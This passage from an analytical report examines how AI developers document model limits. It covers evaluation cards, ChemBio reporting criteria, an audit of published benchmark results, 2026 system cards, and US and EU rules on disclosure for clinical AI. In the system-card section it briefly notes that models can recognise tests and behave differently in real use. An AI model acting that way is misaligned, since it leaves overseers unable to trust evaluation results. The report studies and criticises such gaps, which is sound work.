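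Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" for any claim that a generative model treats groups fairly. Its eight required fields cover the prompts, the groups, the scoring method and the plan for monitoring the model after release. A card for a commercial model would also cover the safety filters and other software around it. This software can refuse requests about some groups more often than others, and a tester who discards refusals would miss the difference. The researchers accept that a developer could still choose prompts that make the model look fair. In response to the concern about box-ticking, they say the card standardises what developers disclose but leaves open what counts as fair.

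### Reporting what a test covered

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that model cards do not link each ability claimed by a developer to a particular test. It proposes a short card that lists the languages and types of input tested. For every result, the card gives the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the metric and how testers prompted the model. TRIPOD-LLM covers similar details for medical studies.

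The researchers tried to fill in cards for three models from the developers' published documents. Qwen3-4B's developer wrote in a blog post that the model's training covered 119 languages, but did not clearly state which ones it had tested. The researchers counted 63 by looking up the languages in each benchmark. For OLMo 2, the only safety result was an average of 80.6 over six datasets, which could come from six scores near 80 or from five scores of 96 and one below 4. For Gemini Flash 2.0, a blog post described an internal safety review without giving its findings.

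When developers test whether a language model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a low score is reassuring, so missing details can hide a poor test that makes a dangerous model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting such tests. For example, developers should state how they prompted the model, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored, and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. The criteria cover only how well developers report a test, so a poor test could still meet all of them.

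Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they let the companies dispute their findings. The comparison used 23 criteria, because some of the criteria are alternatives to each other. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any. No report named specific results that would prove its conclusions wrong.

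In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

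### An audit of 102,000 results

Developers have seldom adopted new forms that they must fill in by hand, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built software that collects published results from existing databases and leaderboards and flags what is missing. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Entries lacking at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
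| Median completeness of the documentation for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% |

The settings most often missing from reported benchmark results were the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length. The length limit can change a score a lot, because a model that is cut off before it reaches an answer gets the question wrong. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outside testers gave 16.6% of them.

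The figures do not measure whether the scores are correct or the benchmarks are good. Reuel and colleagues describe completeness as a measure of "adequacy not rigor". The figures also do not show how many developers discuss their models' limits or report results by subgroup. The collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

The median of 10.7% is equivalent to three of the 28 fields in the researchers' format. Many of the 28 fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had a match for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The other two thirds started with those fields empty, so the median probably reflects benchmarks with no match. Some of these may be thoroughly documented in a paper that the collection did not include.

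The 98.2% figure means that readers can rarely compare two reports of the same test. Most of the single reports came from outsiders. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same for small and large benchmarks.

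### Developers' system cards in 2026

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new language model and its safeguards. It is much longer than the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

Launch announcements are shorter and concentrate on successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A test can't show where a model fails if the model passes all of it.

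In its safety summary, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer cannot tell from a comparison with an older model how often the new one fails. The rate of unsafe answers would halve if it fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, but a model with a 20% rate would need very different supervision from one with a 0.2% rate.

The system cards describe limits more openly. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The update states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognise tests. A model that recognises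 a test may behave differently in real use, which is not a problem for the infection model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 opens by explaining that the company released the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a score for one form may not hold for the other.

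Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after publication. One concerns Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Fable 5 performed best at "high effort", not at "max effort" as the card first stated. A user who assumed the highest setting was always best could get a worse result.

The table compares these passages with the five parts of a complete statement.

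| Part | GPT-6 Astra, update | Fable 5.1, opening | Fable 5, correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group or condition | Settings in general | Certain biology and cybersecurity tasks | Vending-Bench at "max effort" |
| Size of the effect | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| What nobody tested | Other settings, unnamed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Likely consequence | Failures that the tests did not find | Safeguards prevent the task | A lower score than at "high effort" |
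| Advice to the user | Read with the other findings | Not mentioned | None stated, but "high effort" is worth trying |

The passages from Anthropic name a condition that a user could check. OpenAI's warning about "settings" would be true of any test, as would the sentence that a model may not generalise, but its reference to known failures makes it more useful. Short passages cannot include everything, and the developers give many figures elsewhere in the cards. Still, a short list giving each limit, its size and the advice that follows from it would serve a hospital better.

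### The temptation to leave out bad results

Developers write most of these reports about their own products, and a bad result can lose them sales. They can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run. If it tests all ten on the same 200 questions and their mistakes are independent, the best one will score about 75% on average. Publishing only that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about five points.

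McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and have compared new models with competitors' outdated scores. A developer can also report only the safety-test results obtained with safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Companies in other industries have done much worse. For five years, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx.

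Openness about limits may hurt developers less than they fear. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The new cards were associated with a moderate increase in weekly downloads, compared with 92 similar models. However, the cards also explained what the models were for and how to use them, so the experiment does not show that disclosing limits increased downloads.

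One remedy is preregistration, in which the developer publishes the planned tests before running them. Under STREAM, developers also state which results would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered these conditions in advance. For example, the infection model's developer could commit to advising against its use in dialysis patients if it flags fewer than 70 of the next 100 who have an infection. Readers could then tell if the developer dropped the test after a bad result. None of the benchmark records in the June 2026 audit linked to a preregistration, but the field for this link is part of the new format, so developers may not have known to supply one. Preregistration cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of, so developers should still report what they find by searching.

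The other main remedy is to have outsiders test the model and publish the results. Dhar and colleagues want each card to name the outside assessor and link to an assessment of the exact version on sale. They also want developers to provide a form for reporting flaws and a timetable for responding. Some details of weapons tests are too dangerous to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

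Outside testers depend on the developer for access to unreleased versions and internal results. In the June 2026 audit, they too had left out most of the basic settings. Readers need those settings from both the outside tester and the developer to work out why their scores differ.

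## Should the law require developers to disclose limits?

Developers can lose sales by publishing a bad result, and few journals enforce their own reporting rules. A government could make every developer disclose the same things. The United States has done this for the predictive tools in hospital record software since January 2025, when a federal rule called HTI-1 began requiring vendors to show users 31 facts about each tool. A second rule, HTI-5, ends that requirement on 28 December 2026.

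### What HTI-1 made vendors show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software for some Medicare programmes, so vendors that want to sell to hospitals have little choice but to take part. ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1 in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in these records.

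The rule covered any tool that learns from data to predict, classify or recommend. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), a summary by a health technology association, that included everything from simple risk calculators to large language models, however risky the use. Vendors had to describe each tool in plain language, on the screen or behind a link. This description was a kind of model card, and the table compares its main items with the five parts of a complete statement of a limit.

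| Part | Nearest items in HTI-1 | What a vendor could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Group or condition | Uses, settings and populations the vendor warns against | Groups the vendor had never compared |
| Size of the effect | Validity and fairness in test data | Confidence intervals |
| What nobody tested | Descriptions of the training and test data | A list of untested groups |
| Likely consequence | Known risks | How many patients a risk would affect |
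| Advice to the user | Intended and out-of-scope uses | What staff should do instead |

Vendors had to report several items only "when available", including results on outside data, results on the hospital's own patients, and studies of whether the tool improved care. They did have to report validity and fairness in test data and take part in ONC's real-world testing programme, but a vendor with no results on outside data could say so and leave those items empty. A card for the first sepsis alert could therefore have listed only Epic's own AUROC until outside researchers measured a much lower one.

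The full list was required only for tools the record vendor had built itself. If a hospital added another company's tool, the record software only had to show which facts were missing. Vendors also had to analyse risks such as unreliability and unfairness, and publish how they managed them.

### ONC's reasons for removing the cards

ONC explained its reasons in HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the HTI-5 proposal. The first was that nobody seemed to use the cards. Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read them during care. ONC also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.

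The point about clinicians is plausible. Even Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, accepts that few of them read the cards at the bedside. But ONC's source was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to produce the cards, which were then less than four months old. The association (2026) later welcomed the final rule for adopting a number of its recommendations.

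ONC also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared. When it adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would use more sensitive sepsis tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025 it had found no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices. The original estimate may well have been too high, but less than a year is too short to test it. In that time, a hospital would have to read the card, replace its sepsis tool and treat enough patients to see a difference.

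The third reason was cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year. If those savings continued forever, they would be worth about $1.55 billion today at a discount rate of 7% a year. That total is for all of HTI-5, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, so the cards account for only part of it. Some of the cost to vendors also came from a different requirement in the same criterion, that they support tools using any item in a standard list of patient data, even phone numbers. ONC separately proposed to shorten that list.

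Vendors also complained that electronic health record companies faced strict rules while other technology companies with similar products did not. ONC acknowledged the inconsistency but said it lacked the legal power to remove it. This was a flaw in HTI-1, but a law that covered every developer would fix it just as well as having no law at all.

Besides evidence about the cards, the proposal cites a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to revise or rescind actions that conflict with American dominance in AI.

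ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed them anyway. It scaled back its other proposed cuts, dropping 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34.

### Purchasing committees and bedside clinicians

Opponents argued that ONC was thinking of the wrong readers. AMIA (2026), a professional association for health data specialists, wrote that the cards mainly help a health system decide which tools to adopt and how to guide its staff. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, had heard from hospitals that the criterion was one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and introduce AI. A committee might read a card once and make a decision that affects every patient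 in the hospital, so the card could be useful even if nurses ignored it.

But the opponents had little data of their own. The American Hospital Association did not say how many hospitals had used a card, or name one that had turned down a tool because of information on a card. AMIA cited a survey in which 78% of physicians said information about how a tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. That survey covered 2023 and 2024, before the cards were required, and it measured what doctors say they want, which may differ from what they read.

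AMIA also reasonably asked how ONC had looked for evidence. In the same proposal, ONC used vendors' counts to show that clinicians relied on a different function, which reconciles a patient's records from different places. Epic's customers had used it for 66 million medications in 2024. ONC gave no such count for the cards. A count could have shown how often staff opened a card in the software, but not whether a committee had read a copy emailed by the vendor.

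Many hospitals depend on the vendor's figures because they do not produce their own. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models.

| Among hospitals that used predictive models | Share |
|---|---|
| Used models from their record vendor | 79% |
| Had checked accuracy on their own patients | 61% |
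| Had checked for bias on their own patients | 44% |

Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have made these checks. The answers do not show how thorough the checks were. Roughly two in five hospitals with a model did not report testing its accuracy locally, and those hospitals would lose the most if vendors stopped publishing results. The survey came before HTI-1 took effect, so it cannot show whether the cards led more hospitals to test.

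### What the other American rules cover

ONC argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, but neither fully replaces the cards.

The nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose whether their tools used such inputs. Hospitals will still have this duty after December, but vendors will no longer have to give them the information they need to carry it out.

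The FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision tools in record systems fall outside device review, and AMIA argues that FDA guidance from 2026 narrowed the agency's oversight further. When the FDA doesn't review a tool, a clinician's ability to question its output is an important safeguard, and a score is harder to question if the clinician doesn't know what data the model learned from.

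The FDA expects more from software it does review. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, it recommended that companies report performance in subgroups and describe known limitations in the product's labelling, and it included an example model card. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind companies, so they can take a different approach that satisfies the law.

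Buyers can usually read only the public summary of a device's review, which has often left out demographic information. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues found that only 17 of 130 summaries for AI devices mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues looked at 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. A hospital with many patients over 70 could not tell from most of these summaries whether anyone that old had been in the test.

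The FDA may have seen results that the summaries omit, so these audits measure what the public can learn, not what companies tested. Lunde's review of 1,357 of the devices found that few have a published trial, so a buyer may have little evidence beyond the summaries.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than HTI-1 did. For systems it classes as high-risk, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or basic rights. Developers must also test these systems against metrics chosen in advance before selling them.

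The Act requires the instructions to describe performance in specific groups only "when appropriate". The technical documentation that developers write for regulators must also give the degree of accuracy in specific groups, but without that qualification. A regulator might therefore be able to see that a model's sensitivity is 55% in dialysis patients while a hospital's instructions give only the overall 80%. A developer would struggle to defend that omission, but the hospital couldn't challenge it without knowing about it.

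None of these duties has started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) describes an amendment that postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. European device law already requires instructions that warn of known risks, so hospitals there have some information in the meantime. But it is too early to know whether the Act's more detailed instructions help hospitals choose better tools.

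| Rule | Who must disclose limits | Who can read the details | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | Vendors of certified record software | Users of the software | Ends on 28 December |
| US nondiscrimination rule | No developer, since the duty is on hospitals | Nobody, unless the hospital asks | In force |
| FDA device review | Makers of software that counts as a device | The FDA in full, the public in summary | In force, with non-binding guidance on subgroups |
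| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems | Buyers in the instructions, regulators in full | Starts in 2027 or 2028 |

### Contracts and voluntary cards

American hospitals can still ask vendors for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. Hospitals can use a free model card from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, which designed the card with HTI-1 in mind. The card has entries for known risks and limitations, settings where the tool should not be used, and test results on usefulness, fairness and safety. Vendors fill in the card themselves, and no law requires them to.

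Disclosure could in principle spread without a law. If buyers assumed that a vendor with no model card had something to hide, every vendor with decent results would want to publish them. But buyers would have to notice the missing card and be able to change vendors. Most hospitals that use predictive models get them from their record-system vendor, and replacing a record system is a huge undertaking. If the vendor doesn't disclose the limits of a sepsis alert, the hospital can turn the alert off, but it may not have a replacement.

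Large buyers are in a better position, as Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments shows. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, over problems that included late decisions and denials that looked wrong. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. These figures do not prove that the reviewers were right each time, but they could only have come from records of the tool in use, not from a card written before launch.

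A small clinic has little leverage over a national software company. NACHC (2026), which represents community health centres, told ONC that its members often rely on outside vendors to carry out federal technology rules and lack the in-house technical capacity that parts of the proposal assumed. AMIA warned that vendors could charge extra for functions that certification used to guarantee, and that smaller providers might be unable to afford them. The need for help goes beyond small clinics. In June 2026, HHS leaders said that the health sector had asked the department for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

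A public register would suit these buyers better than contracts, because one published card would serve every hospital. AMIA suggested central or public collections of cards, which would let buyers compare products in one place. A law could require vendors to publish perhaps ten items there instead of building 31 into each product. The ten would cover the intended patients, sensitivity and PPV at a stated threshold, calibration, results by site and subgroup with confidence intervals, and the groups on which nobody tested the tool. That would answer ONC's objection about busy clinicians, since the readers would be people choosing a tool, and it would probably cost vendors less. The objection about unequal treatment would remain unless Congress extended the duty to companies outside ONC's certification programme.
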